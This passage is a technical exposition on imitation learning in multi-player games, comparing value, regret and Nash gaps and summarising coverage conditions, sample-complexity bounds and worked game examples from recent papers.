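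For an expert that never randomises, they then track the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in a whole trajectory. Until the first disagreement the two are on the same path, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the clone is acting, and the analysis needs no correction for drift. A disagreement costs at most R, the range of the total reward. With N demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the loss is at most

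8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

with probability 1 − δ. The horizon enters only through R and the size of Π. If the reward is a single win or loss at the end, R does not grow with the length of the game. If the player can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H. To keep the loss below 1 point over 100 steps, the learner needs demonstrations on the order of 100 · log|Π|, where the older analysis required 10,000 · log|Π|. This assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a neural network usually does. Learning a separate policy for each step brings back a factor of H.

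The bound εH² is still correct for a given ε. Losses of that order occur when mistakes are spread thinly across many games, as in the example above, where 39% of games contain a mistake. A clone that has learned this way from many demonstrations doesn't have that pattern, because only a small share of its games contain any disagreement with the expert. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss, adjusted for reward scale, did not increase with the horizon.

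These results apply directly to the value gap because it treats the group as one agent. But players in equilibrium often have to randomise, and the guarantee for randomising experts is weaker. For them, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N instead of 1/N, and with rewards at every step the learner again needs on the order of H² demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general, even one that can query the expert.

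The slow term in the bound depends on the variance of the expert's expected reward across the actions it might draw. When an imitator replaces one player in a Nash equilibrium, this variance is zero because, by the indifference principle, all the actions the expert mixes are equally good. The imitator's loss therefore shrinks at the fast rate. When imitators replace every player, each player's reward also depends on the actions the others draw, so the variance is usually positive and the bound gives only the slow rate.

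Later work studies learners that cannot represent the expert's policy, for example because their network is too small. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the learner with the best policy it could have represented. They prove that any objective that scores one action at a time, as the usual ones do, can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor of order H. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), cloning depended strongly on the horizon and DAgger more weakly. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert, which suggests that the main cause is the learner's limited policies rather than a shortage of demonstrations.

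Noise in the demonstrations can be even more damaging. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step. To do as well as the expert would without the noise, a learner needs a number of H-step demonstrations that grows roughly as 1/(1−η)^H. If noise replaces one action in ten, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 is free of it. A learner that can query the noisy expert along its own path needs a number of rounds that grows only as H². This matters for games because recorded players are seldom exactly in equilibrium, and their lapses act like noise if the aim is to match what they would have earned without them.

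*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that can query the expert may need to represent only the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward after each action, and not the expert's policy. Such a learner can match the expert's return without reproducing how the expert chooses among equally good actions. With a single player, ignoring those choices doesn't reduce the return. In a game, they include the probabilities with which an equilibrium player mixes its actions, so making reward easier to match in this way can also make the equilibrium harder to recover.

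### From a small regret gap to an equilibrium

A small regret gap is a stronger guarantee in one respect, because it limits what players can gain by disobeying. Its definition can be rearranged as

R(σ) = R(σᴱ) + RegretGap(σ).

Tang and colleagues prove their Theorem 4.4 simply by adding two bounds. If the experts are in a δ₁-approximate correlated equilibrium, none of them can gain more than δ₁ by deviating. If the regret gap is also at most δ₂, no player can gain more than δ₁ + δ₂ by deviating under the imitator.

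The guarantee depends on the experts as well as the learner. If drivers could have saved 20 minutes by ignoring the old app, they could save the same 20 minutes by ignoring a new app with a regret gap of zero. The guarantee also covers only the deviations included in the regret calculation. If that calculation includes avoiding tolls but not cutting through side streets, a small regret gap doesn't limit how much time drivers could save by taking side streets.

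### From a small regret gap to the experts' reward

Even a regret gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the players earn what the experts earned. Tang and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 4.2 with a coordination game. Two players each choose A or B, and both are paid only if they choose the same action.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
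| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the experts both choose B and earn 2, while the imitators both choose A and earn 1. An imitator that switched alone would earn 0, so the Nash gap is 0, but the value gap is 1. In another equilibrium, each player chooses A two-thirds of the time and earns only 2/3 on average, so the value gap is 4/3.

The loss can be as large as the rewards allow. If both players get 1 when they both choose B and −1 otherwise, both always choosing A is still an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets −1. Over H rounds, each player gets 2H less than if both had always chosen B.

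In a game with one state, a learner that accurately copies experts who always choose B will also choose B, so it avoids this problem. The danger is greater for a learner that searches for an equilibrium by other means, such as self-play, because every Nash equilibrium has a Nash gap of zero, so the learner can't use the gap to identify which one it has found.

Tang and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 shows that if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function, not just the true one, then the value gap is also zero for every reward function, provided the players may deviate in any way. The proof considers one state s and joint action a at a time, with a reward of −1 for every player whenever the group plays a in s, and 0 otherwise. A player can avoid the penalty by never playing its part of a in s. Its gain is the total penalty it would otherwise have incurred, H · ρ(s, a), where ρ is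 here the average occupancy measure over the H steps.

If the regret gap is never above zero, the imitators can't play any joint action in any state more often than the experts do. Both occupancy measures add up to 1, so they must be equal. Equal occupancy measures give equal rewards under any reward function.

In the coordination game, the imitators fail under a reward function that penalizes the agents when both choose A. Each imitator would gain 1 by switching to B, while the experts already avoid the penalty and have nothing to gain, so the regret gap for that reward function is 1. There is a reason to aim for this stronger condition when a learner has no access to rewards, since it can't determine which reward function is the true one. But matching the occupancy measure isn't enough to meet the condition. The imitators that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma match the measure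 exactly and still have a positive regret gap.

### Zero-sum games and single players

In a two-player zero-sum game, the first player can secure its equilibrium reward, v, against any opponent, so its best response to the second imitator earns at least v. If the first player can gain no more than ε by deviating, it must already be earning at least v − ε. The same argument applies to the second player, and therefore

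ValueGap(π) ≤ NashGap(π).

In the matching pennies example, the second player loses 0.04 compared with the experts, and the Nash gap is 0.24. In these games, recovering an equilibrium guarantees the experts' reward, but imitators can earn that reward without recovering an equilibrium, as those that always choose rock do. The argument that an equilibrium guarantees the experts' reward fails in the coordination game, because a player whose partner chooses A cannot earn 2 whatever it does.

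In zero-sum games, the records can also mix several equilibria without causing a problem. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut and colleagues note that the equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set. In a single-round game, this means a blend of two equilibrium policies is also an equilibrium policy. That doesn't hold in the coordination game. Suppose half the recorded pairs always chose A and the other half B. Two players cloned separately from these records would choose each action half the time and earn 0.75 on average, while the recorded players averaged 1.5. Either clone could raise its own reward to 1 by always choosing B.

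With a single player, the regret gap equals the value gap, even if the expert is not optimal, because subtracting one regret from the other cancels the best achievable reward. In the coordination game it doesn't cancel, because a player can earn at most 2 when the other player is an expert who chooses B, but at most 1 when the other player is an imitator who chooses A.

The two measures also agree for one newcomer among experts in Nash equilibrium, because the experts' policies are fixed and the newcomer faces a single-player problem. If the newcomer chooses A while its expert partner chooses B, it earns 0 instead of 2 and could gain the same 2 points by switching. Research on single-player imitation could therefore use the value gap alone.

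### Which objective to use

Performance matching is enough if the participants reliably follow the policy they are given. Tang and colleagues accept that many real participants may not be strategic, and that the value gap is then a reasonable objective. For example, one company may control every robot in a warehouse, or a researcher may need simulated traffic in which the imitator drives every car. No participant in these systems has its own interests that could lead it to deviate.

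Performance matching can also be a reasonable goal when participants are free to choose. The Nash gap measures the gain from the best possible deviation, however hard that deviation is to find. In the junction game, player 1 has to change its action at two successive steps before it sees any reward, and a real participant might never try that. Some deviations are harmless, and some, like this one, help everyone. An equilibrium can also be a traffic jam, so a policy that gives people good journeys may be worth having even if a few of them could do slightly better by ignoring it.

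People don't need to calculate a best response to find a profitable deviation. They can find one by trial and error, and in a large group only one person has to discover it and tell the others. Once somebody deviates, the value gap no longer describes what anyone earns, even those who still obey. In the prisoner's dilemma, two obedient imitators earn 30 each, but if one starts defecting, the other gets 0. Freihaut and colleagues give a similar reason for learning equilibria: exploitable policies can lead to socially undesirable behaviour.

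A small Nash gap gives the most protection in two-player zero-sum games. One player's gain there is the other's loss, so the gap also limits how much a player who follows the learned policy can lose when the opponent deviates. In other games, it limits only how much a player can gain by deviating alone. It doesn't protect the others from a player who deviates by mistake or out of malice, or from two players who deviate together.

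A navigation company whose users choose their own routes therefore needs both guarantees. Logs of obedient drivers can be enough to achieve a small value gap, but they are enough for a small regret gap only if they also include the old app's responses in states a disobedient driver could cause.

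## What must the demonstrations contain for an equilibrium to be recoverable?

If the navigation company must learn from a fixed set of recordings, the number it needs for a small regret gap depends on how often a deviating driver would cause each traffic state and how often that state appears in the recordings.

### Experts who visit every state

The simplest sufficient condition is what Tang and colleagues call β-coverage, which requires the experts to spend at least a share β > 0 of their time in every state. With enough demonstrations, the learner then knows what the experts would do in any state a deviator could reach.

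Rock-paper-scissors has only one state, so β is 1. The experts in the repeated prisoner's dilemma never break trust, so β is 0 and the condition fails. But suppose each expert defects by mistake in one round out of a hundred while trust lasts. A single mistake breaks trust for good, so the experts now spend about 15% of their discounted time in the state of broken trust. Their recordings then include the punishment, and β is about 0.15.

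Recovering an equilibrium is harder in larger games. The shares add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1 divided by the number of states. It can be far smaller, and Tang and colleagues warn that 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon. For example, if reaching a state takes 20 successive choices, each of which the experts make half the time, they reach it in about one game in a million.

The guarantee also depends on how much damage one action can do. Take a state, a joint action, a player i and a deviation φᵢ. Compare what player i expects to earn in two cases:

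- Everyone else follows the experts' policy from this state on, and player i deviates by φᵢ.
- The group plays the chosen joint action once and then continues in the same way.

The game is u-recoverable if the two amounts never differ by more than u for any state, action, player and deviation. In most traffic, a wrong turn delays a driver by a few minutes, so u is small. A crash that blocks the road for the rest of the day makes u large. In the prisoner's dilemma, one defection ends cooperation permanently, so u is of the order of the horizon, which is the worst case.

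If cloning has an average error of ε over the states the experts visit, Tang and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 gives, up to a constant,

RegretGap(σ) ≤ εuH/β.

As in the proof for the value gap, a handover moves through the game one step at a time. But here the imitators play first and the experts then take over, with player i deviating throughout. Moving the handover by one step changes one joint action, after which the experts play, so player i's expected reward changes by at most u times the difference between the imitators' and experts' policies in that state. Over H steps, the change is at most uH times the average error in the states that the deviation leads to.

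The learner's error is bounded only in the states the experts visit. A deviator could spend all its time in a state where the experts spend a share β of theirs, so the average error along its path can be as high as ε/β. The value gap under the deviation is therefore at most εuH/β. The same argument bounds the ordinary value gap, and the experts' own regret cancels.

If the horizon H is 100, u is 5 and ε is 0.001, then εuH/β is 0.5 points when β is 1 and 50 points when β is 0.01.

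Occupancy matching has the same bound, provided the method can use any reward function to tell the imitators from the experts. Tang and colleagues prove this by showing that an occupancy error of ε implies a cloning error of at most 2ε and applying the bound for cloning. Occupancy matching's advantage over cloning for the value gap doesn't carry over, because it detects only the drift of obedient imitators.

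### Small errors in rare states

Tang and colleagues alter their junction game to show that the factor 1/β reflects a real difficulty. The experts never visit the junction in the original game, but in the new version they reach it in a fraction 2β of games. There they play a₂a₁ half the time, which leads to the upper track and its rewards, and a₃a₃ the other half, which leads to the lower track and earns nothing.

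Suppose the game lasts 100 steps, the upper track offers 98 points, and the experts visit the junction in 2% of games. This means they reach the upper track in 1% of games. Each state belongs to a single step of this game, so we can count β per game, which gives β = 0.01.

Suppose the imitators differ from the experts only at the junction, where they play a₁a₁ instead of a₃a₃. Both joint actions lead to the lower track, so no obedient player notices. The mistake affects half of the decisions at the junction. The group reaches the junction in 2% of games and spends one step out of 100 there. The cloning error and the occupancy error are both 0.0002.

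Now player 1 deviates by playing a₂ at both the start and the junction, so it reaches the junction in every game. The expert player 2 plays a₃ there half the time, which blocks the way up, so player 1 earns 49 on average. The imitator of player 2 always plays a₁ there, so player 1 earns 98. An error of 0.0002 thus produces a regret gap of 49, about a quarter of εuH/β. If the experts visited the junction half as often, the measured error from the same mistake would be half as large, but the gap would still be 49.

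These experts are not in equilibrium, since player 1 could gain 48 by deviating from its expert policy. The regret gap excludes that 48 and measures only the regret the imitators add.

### Reweighting the recordings

The obvious response is to penalise mistakes more heavily in states that a deviator would visit often. Tang and colleagues do this in an algorithm called MALICE, which extends a single-player method called ALICE. Each round has four steps:

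1. For every player and every deviation, run the game with that player deviating and the others following the current imitators.
2. Divide the deviator's frequency in each state by the experts' frequency in that state.
3. Multiply the cloning error in each recorded state by this ratio, average over the recordings, and keep the result for whichever deviation makes it largest.
4. Update the policy to reduce this worst-case error, using an online learning method that takes all earlier rounds into account.

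In the altered junction game, the deviator reaches the junction in every game and the experts reach it in one game out of 50, so the deviator reaches it 50 times as often. Multiplying the error of 0.0002 by this ratio gives 0.01, which the learner is much less likely to accept.

Tang and colleagues prove that if the reweighted error is ε, the regret gap is of order εuH, with no 1/β factor. They also give an example in which the gap is that large, so the bound can't be improved. But this ε is a different quantity from the ε in the bound for cloning. Reweighting makes the learner focus on the right states but adds no information about them. If the company has 1,000 recorded games and the experts visited the junction in 20 of them, the learner still has to estimate their behaviour there from 20 examples.

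MALICE also requires more than cloning does. The learner has to run the game or a simulator and know how often the experts visit each state. The experts still have to visit every state, or some of the ratios would be infinite. The algorithm also tries every deviation separately. A deviation assigns an action to each combination of state and recommendation, so a player with two actions and ten states has 2²⁰ deviations, about a million. Freihaut and colleagues list the amount of computation as exponential. Tang and colleagues call their algorithms idealised and leave practical versions to future work.

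Viano and colleagues point out that these bounds describe how an error spreads through the game, but not how many demonstrations a learner needs to make that error small.

### Only the states a deviator would reach

β-coverage asks for more than the problem requires. Suppose a game has a button that costs a player 50 points and opens a room where nobody can win anything. No sensible player would press it, whatever the others do, so an imitator's behaviour in the room can't give anyone a reason to deviate. Yet β-coverage fails unless the experts visit the room.

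In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues replace the condition with one that ignores such states. They study two-player zero-sum games with experts in Nash equilibrium. Write μᴱ and νᴱ for the experts' policies, μ̂ and ν̂ for the cloned ones, μ* for a best response to ν̂ and ν* for a best response to μ̂. For each state s, let D(s) be its share of the recorded states, and let d(s; μ, ν) be the share of time that the players spend in s when they follow μ and ν. Deviation coverage depends on two ratios:

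C₁ = maxₛ d(s; μ*, νᴱ) / D(s)

C₂ = maxₛ d(s; μᴱ, ν*) / D(s).

Each ratio compares how often a deviator would visit a state with how often the state appears in the recordings. If player 1's best response would spend 10% of the time in some state, and that state makes up 0.1% of the recordings, then C₁ is at least 100. If the state never appears in the recordings, C₁ is infinite. States that no best response visits have no effect.

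The concentrability coefficient C is the sum of the two ratios in this paper and the larger of them in the group's later work, so the two definitions differ by at most a factor of two. Under β-coverage, neither ratio can exceed 1/β, so C is finite. The converse is false, because the button game has a finite C without β-coverage.

With N recorded samples, the Nash gap of the cloned policies is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

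8C/(1−γ)² · √( |S| A_max log²(2|S|/δ) / N ),

where |S| is the number of states and A_max is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. The logarithm is squared under the root. The Nash gap here is the sum of the two players' gains from deviating, so the bound also holds for the maximum.

The proof has four steps. The Nash gap is V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μ̂, ν*), where V is player 1's value. Because the experts are in equilibrium, V(μᴱ, νᴱ) is at least V(μ*, νᴱ) and at most V(μᴱ, ν*). Adding and subtracting it therefore splits the gap:

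NashGap ≤ [ V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μ*, νᴱ) ] + [ V(μᴱ, ν*) − V(μ̂, ν*) ].

In the term V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μ*, νᴱ), player 1 plays the deviation μ* in both values, and only player 2's policy differs. The performance difference lemma turns this gap into the clone's error in copying player 2, averaged over the states visited when player 1 plays μ* and player 2 plays νᴱ, and multiplied by 1/(1−γ)². The other term works the same way with the players' roles exchanged.

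The learner has no data from that deviation, so the third step is a change of measure. Write e(s) for the clone's error in state s. Then

Σ d(s; μ*, νᴱ) e(s) = Σ D(s) · [ d(s; μ*, νᴱ)/D(s) ] · e(s) ≤ C₁ · Σ D(s) e(s).

The last sum is the average error over the recorded states, which cloning reduces. A standard estimate for counting methods completes the proof by showing that this average shrinks in proportion to √(|S| A_max/N), ignoring the logarithmic factor.

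Solving the bound for N shows that the number of samples grows as C²/ε², where ε is now the largest acceptable Nash gap, so doubling the coefficient C quadruples the data needed. The constants are very pessimistic. For a game with three states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a coefficient of 10, the formula gives about 640 billion samples to guarantee a gap of 0.1 with 90% confidence. The bound shows what the amount of data depends on, but it is much less useful for planning how much to collect.

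A learner can't evaluate the coefficient in advance, because μ* and ν* are best responses to policies it hasn't learned yet, under rewards it never observes. It therefore needs a bound that holds whatever it learns, which C_max provides by taking the largest value of the coefficient over all pairs of policies the learner might produce. Confusingly, the first version of the paper uses the term "single policy deviation" coefficient where the conference version, which Freihaut and colleagues published in December 2025, uses "all policy deviation".

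### Rational deviations are not enough

One could require less than a finite C_max by considering only deviations that are best responses to the experts. We can call these rational deviations and write C_E for the coefficient that counts only them. Because the experts are in equilibrium, a rational deviation leaves the deviator's reward against an expert unchanged. A learner whose recordings cover these deviations has seen how the experts respond to every move an opponent could make against them without losing reward.

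This much coverage is necessary. Freihaut and colleagues prove this using their zero-sum game with an unvisited junction, where C_E is infinite. Whatever the learner chooses at the junction, an opponent can exploit that choice for the rest of play in some version of the game. Even with unlimited demonstrations and full knowledge of the transitions, every algorithm has a Nash gap of order 1/(1−γ) in some version.

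In May 2025, it was an open question whether a finite C_E is also enough. As a learner sees more data, its policies should approach the experts', so best responses to its policies should come to resemble best responses to the experts. The paper suggests that the coefficient would therefore tend to C_E. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut and colleagues use their three-state game to show that this can fail.

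In that game, player 2 either moves to a harmless state, which pays nothing, or enters a pennies state, where player 1 receives these amounts from player 2:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1 + Δ | −1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1 | 1 |

Δ is a small positive number that favours player 1. If player 1 shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is (2 + Δ)p − 1 when player 2 shows heads and 1 − 2p when player 2 shows tails. These are equal at p = 2/(4 + Δ), where player 1 earns Δ/(4 + Δ) on average whatever player 2 does. With Δ = 0.5, an expert playing as player 1 shows heads 44.4% of the time and earns 1/9 on average. An expert playing as player 2 would lose the same amount by entering the pennies state, so it always chooses the harmless state.

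The experts' recordings include the start and the harmless state. Player 2's only best response to the expert is to avoid the pennies state, and player 1 cannot affect which state comes next, so rational deviations reach only states in the recordings and C_E is 1. But suppose the clone of player 1 always shows heads in the pennies state. Player 2's best response is then to enter that state and show tails, which wins a full point. C_max has to account for this clone. C_max equals 1 divided by the pennies state's share of the records made after player 2's choice, so it is infinite if the experts never go there.

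The clone approaches the expert only in states recorded in the demonstrations, so a best response to the clone may never come to resemble a best response to the expert.

### What no algorithm can do without coverage

A clone that always shows heads is a poor guess, and a better algorithm might guess well. To rule this out, Freihaut and colleagues use two versions of the game, with Δ = 0.25 and Δ = 0.5, whose recordings are identical. The experts would show heads 47.1% of the time in one and 44.4% in the other. The best compromise is about 45.8%, and with it player 1 falls short of its equilibrium reward by about 0.028 per round in either version. To make the loss grow with the length of the game, they let the players repeat the pennies round for the remaining H − 1 steps. Their conclusion is that, for any algorithm that learns from fixed recordings, there is a game with a finite C_E and an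 infinite C_max in which the expected Nash gap is at least

(H − 1)/60.

In a 100-step game, this is 1.65 points out of a possible 200. The constant is small because the two versions are similar, but the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, and no amount of data reduces it.

The proof measures this gap inside the pennies state, and one detail of the game has to change for the gap to hold from the start of the game. Against the compromise, player 2 still loses a little by entering the pennies state, because player 1 has a built-in advantage there. Player 2 loses nothing in the harmless state, so it would stay out and never exploit the flaw in the clone. Player 2 has no reason to enter even against a clone that shows heads exactly half the time.

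The repair is to set player 1's reward in the harmless state slightly below the equilibrium value of the pennies state. Player 2 still avoids the pennies state against an expert, but almost any weakness in player 1's clone makes entering it profitable. The bound from the start is then about half as large, because player 2's clone never enters the pennies state, so its mistakes there no longer count.

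A learner in this game would need recordings of player 1's replies to a move that is bad against player 1. *Offline* reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed dataset, has a similar requirement even though the dataset includes the rewards, so unseen rewards are not the only reason for it. According to *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026), learning a Nash equilibrium offline requires data covering every deviation by a single player, whereas a single-player task often needs data on just one good policy.

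### How many demonstrations

Now suppose the recordings do include the pennies state. The experts never reach that state in their ordinary play, so some of the recordings must come from other games. Someone may have started a few games there, or an unusual opponent may have entered it while an expert was playing as player 1. Let the pennies state make up one in 1,000 of the states recorded after player 2's choice, so that C_max is 1,000.

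Against an opponent who notices, the clone loses about 0.02 points per round for each percentage point of error in its estimate of the probability of heads. After n observations, the observed share of heads typically differs from the true one by 0.5/√n. With 100 observations, that is 5 percentage points, so the clone loses about 0.1 points per round. The learner needs about 100,000 demonstrations to see the pennies state 100 times.

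The same reasoning gives C_max/ε² demonstrations for a coefficient C_max and a gap ε. A gap of 0.05 would take 400,000 demonstrations, because halving the error requires four times as many observations of the same rare state.

Freihaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. They again compare two versions of the game, this time with Δ = ε and Δ = 2ε. The experts' probabilities of showing heads in the pennies state differ by only about ε/8 between the versions, so a few observations could easily come from either. The proof uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits how reliably any procedure can tell two random sources apart. After n observations in the pennies state, the expected loss for one player there is, in at least one version, no smaller than

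(ε/30) · exp(−nε²/8).

The exponential stays close to 1 until n approaches 8/ε². Before then, every algorithm confuses the two versions often enough to lose an amount proportional to ε. Each observation takes about C_max demonstrations, so the dataset must contain at least on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations. As with the (H − 1)/60 result, the harmless state must give slightly less reward than the pennies state for the loss to count from the start.

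Freihaut and colleagues conclude that behavioural cloning is rate-optimal among methods that learn from fixed recordings. They mean that the data cloning needs grows as 1/ε² when the learner demands a smaller gap, and that no other method can make it grow more slowly. They don't mean that cloning uses the least data possible. The other factors in the two bounds do not match:

| What the number of demonstrations depends on | Enough for cloning | Necessary for every algorithm |
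|---|---|---|
| Nash gap ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Deviation coverage | C_max² | C_max |
| Horizon | H⁴ | not in the bound |
| Number of states | S | not in the bound |
| Number of actions | A_max | not in the bound |

With a C_max of 1,000 and a gap of 0.1, the extra power of C_max alone raises the number of demonstrations from 100,000 to 100 million. A horizon of 10 multiplies the larger figure by another 10,000. A better method might need far less data than the guarantee for cloning requires, or cloning itself might need less than the bound in the proof. The extra power of C_max seems likely to come from the proof, because the change of measure applies the worst state's ratio to every state, and in the three-state game cloning needs only about C_max/ε² demonstrations. Freihaut and colleagues leave open the best possible dependence on the horizon, the states and the actions.

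### Where the missing states could come from

The proof for cloning shows fairly exactly which recordings are useful. The states that matter are those in which one player deviates and the other still plays as an expert, and the learner needs to see the expert's reply in them. The deviator's actions don't have to be good.

Mistakes by the experts can be surprisingly effective at revealing what they do in states they would otherwise never reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects at once spends 90% of the discounted time in the state of broken trust. Experts who slip in one round out of a hundred spend 15% of theirs there, so the ratio of the deviator's share to the experts' is about 6. If the experts never slipped, the ratio would be infinite. But this depends on one slip being enough to reach that state. If it took three slips in a row, the experts would hardly ever show what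 they do there.

A company that knows how the game moves between states can also check its recordings for gaps without knowing any rewards. For each recorded state, it checks whether the recordings contain every state that could follow if any one player changed its action while the others chose among the actions the experts use there. If they always do, no player can leave the recorded states by deviating alone, however long it continues, and C_max is finite. A missing state may be harmless, because it may be reachable only through a move that no player would ever want to make, like the 50-point button.

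Finding C_max is much harder. Freihaut and colleagues can calculate it for their three-state game but report that doing so is already hard in a simple grid world, where two players move around a small board. Real traffic has too many states to list or record individually. Viano and colleagues therefore measure coverage on features that many states share. A company whose old software still runs can query it in states missing from the logs.

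## In which games is copying the experts' behaviour enough?

A learner usually can't compute deviation coverage, so Bergerault and colleagues look for properties of the game that make a small imitation error imply a small Nash gap. In the simplest case, the experts visit every state, and an imitator that matches their occupancy measure exactly has a Nash gap of zero. In practice, recordings may leave out the actions, and an imitator trained on limited data never matches the experts exactly.

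### Matching states without their actions

Some recordings show where everyone was but not what they chose. A traffic camera, for instance, records cars' positions but not the advice each driver received. A learner can still try to reproduce how often the experts visit each state, but this can fail badly, as in the three-state game of Bergerault and colleagues.

The game has two players who receive the same rewards and each choose between a₁ and a₂. It is equally likely to start in any of the three states, so under any policy the players spend at least (1−γ)/3 of the discounted time in each state. The experts always play a₁a₁, spend a third of their time in each state and earn 2/3 per step on average. If the players choose different actions, both get −1, the lowest possible reward, so neither expert gains by switching alone.

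Suppose the imitators always play a₁a₂. They too spend a third of their time in each state, because different movements can produce the same frequencies. Someone who walks clockwise round a triangular path passes each corner as often as someone who walks round it anticlockwise. But the imitators earn −1 at every step. Player 2 can put this right alone by switching to a₁, which restores the experts' joint action and raises its reward by 5/3 per step. The Nash gap is therefore at least

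(5/3)/(1−γ),

or 167 out of a possible 200 when γ is 0.99. The value gap is just as large. Matching state frequencies would have secured the experts' reward only if rewards depended on the state alone.

Recordings that include actions would reveal the mistake immediately, because player 2's imitator has a cloning error of 2, the maximum. From here on, the recordings include actions.

### Dominant strategies

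Missing replies can't matter if a player's best policy doesn't depend on how the others reply. A policy is a dominant strategy if it is a best response to everything the other players might do:

Vᵢ(πᵢᴱ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every πᵢ and π₋ᵢ.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is dominant.

If every expert plays a dominant strategy and no player's clone has a cloning error above ε, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

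NashGap(π) ≤ 2nε/(1−γ)².

The proof begins by replacing the unknown best response. The expert's own policy is a best response to the clones, whatever they do in unrecorded states, so player i can gain at most Vᵢ(πᵢᴱ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π). Adding and subtracting the experts' value splits this into

[ Vᵢ(πᵢᴱ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᴱ) ] + [ Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

The right-hand bracket is the ordinary value gap, which is at most nε/(1−γ)². The left-hand bracket compares two groups in which player i follows the expert policy and only the other n − 1 players differ, so the performance difference lemma bounds it by (n−1)ε/(1−γ)². The two bounds add up to (2n−1)ε/(1−γ)², which Bergerault and colleagues round up. Both brackets involve only the cloning error in states the experts visit, so the bound needs no coverage coefficient.

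Suppose two experts play the prisoner's dilemma over infinitely many rounds, with γ = 0.9, and always defect. The game has a single state, so no policy can respond to earlier rounds. Each clone cooperates by mistake in one round out of 200, which gives a cloning error of 0.01. The bound is 4 × 0.01/0.01 = 4 for rewards between −1 and 1, or 20 points in this game, where payoffs go up to 5. But a clone could gain only about 0.05 points by always defecting. The bound is much larger because it allows for mistakes that ruin the rest of the game, whereas a mistake here loses about one point and doesn't affect later rounds.

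Dominance is a demanding condition in games with memory, because a dominant strategy has to be best against every policy, including those that reward or punish earlier actions. In the two-state prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects against an expert earns 14, while one who cooperates earns 30. Defecting is therefore no longer dominant, although the payoffs in each round are the same. Route planning also lacks a dominant strategy, because the quickest road depends on where the other drivers go.

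Some games are designed to have dominant strategies. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to them, whatever the others bid. This strategy may no longer be dominant if the same bidders meet repeatedly and can retaliate.

### When the best response changes only a little

Bergerault and colleagues relax dominance by allowing a player's best response to depend on the other players' behaviour, as long as small changes in that behaviour don't change the best response much. They call this best-response continuity. Suppose the joint policy of all players except player i differs from the experts' by at most ε, averaged over the states the experts visit. The game is δ-continuous at the experts' equilibrium if every best response by player i then differs from player i's expert policy by at most δ(ε),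 averaged over the same states. The value of δ(ε) lies between 0, for no change, and 2, for a completely different policy.

The Nash gap is then at most

[ 2nε + δ(ε) ] / (1−γ)².

The proof is the same as for dominant strategies, except that the deviator now plays a best response πᵢ* instead of πᵢᴱ, and δ(ε) accounts for the difference between them. Only one best response has to be close to the expert's policy, since all best responses earn the same. Dominance is the case δ = 0. With more than two players, the others' joint error can be up to n − 1 times the largest individual error, so the last term should be δ((n−1)ε) to cover the worst case.

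The bound shrinks to zero with the cloning error only if δ does too, and in the two-state prisoner's dilemma δ does not. A clone that always cooperates matches the recordings exactly, so ε is 0. But the best response to that clone is to defect in the state of trust, where the expert cooperates. Since this is the only state the experts visit and the policy there changes as much as it can, δ(0) is 2. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 200, although the largest possible gap for rewards between −1 and 1 is 20. Best-response continuity therefore rules out equilibria that depend on threats that never appear in the recordings.

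It also rules out some games in which cloning works well. For example, when the rock-paper-scissors clone chooses rock 33.4% of the time, its opponent's best response is to choose paper every time, whereas the expert would choose it a third of the time. The difference between these two policies is 4/3, however slight the clone's bias towards rock. But the opponent gains only a thousandth of a point per round, and that gain shrinks smoothly to zero as the bias does.

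When experts randomise, the actions they randomise over earn exactly the same by the indifference principle, so a tiny error in the opponent's clone can break the tie and make one action the best. δ is therefore small mainly when experts have a clear best action in each state. For experts who randomise, the coverage bound of Freihaut and colleagues gives a better guarantee, because it depends directly on the clone's error and doesn't require the best response to stay the same.

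### Rarely visited states

Bergerault and colleagues show that, even when the experts visit every state, no single guarantee ensures that a nearly exact copy has a small Nash gap in all such games. For any positive error ε, there is a game in which a best response changes as much as possible.

The example has a rarely visited state in which player 2 makes the important decision. Player 1 can go there directly or by a long detour. In that state, one of player 2's actions gives player 2 a point and makes player 1 lose a point. The other gives player 1 a point and player 2 nothing. The expert playing as player 2 chooses the action that gives it a point, so the expert playing as player 1 takes the detour to postpone the loss.

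Suppose γ is 0.9, the direct route to the final state takes one step, the detour takes 51, and the game then stays in that state permanently. The experts spend 0.9⁵¹, or 0.46%, of their discounted time there. If player 2's clone is perfect everywhere else but always chooses the wrong action in the final state, its cloning error is only 0.009. Player 1 now does best by arriving as soon as possible, since it earns 9 points by the direct route and about 0.05 by the detour. The Nash gap is therefore about 9.

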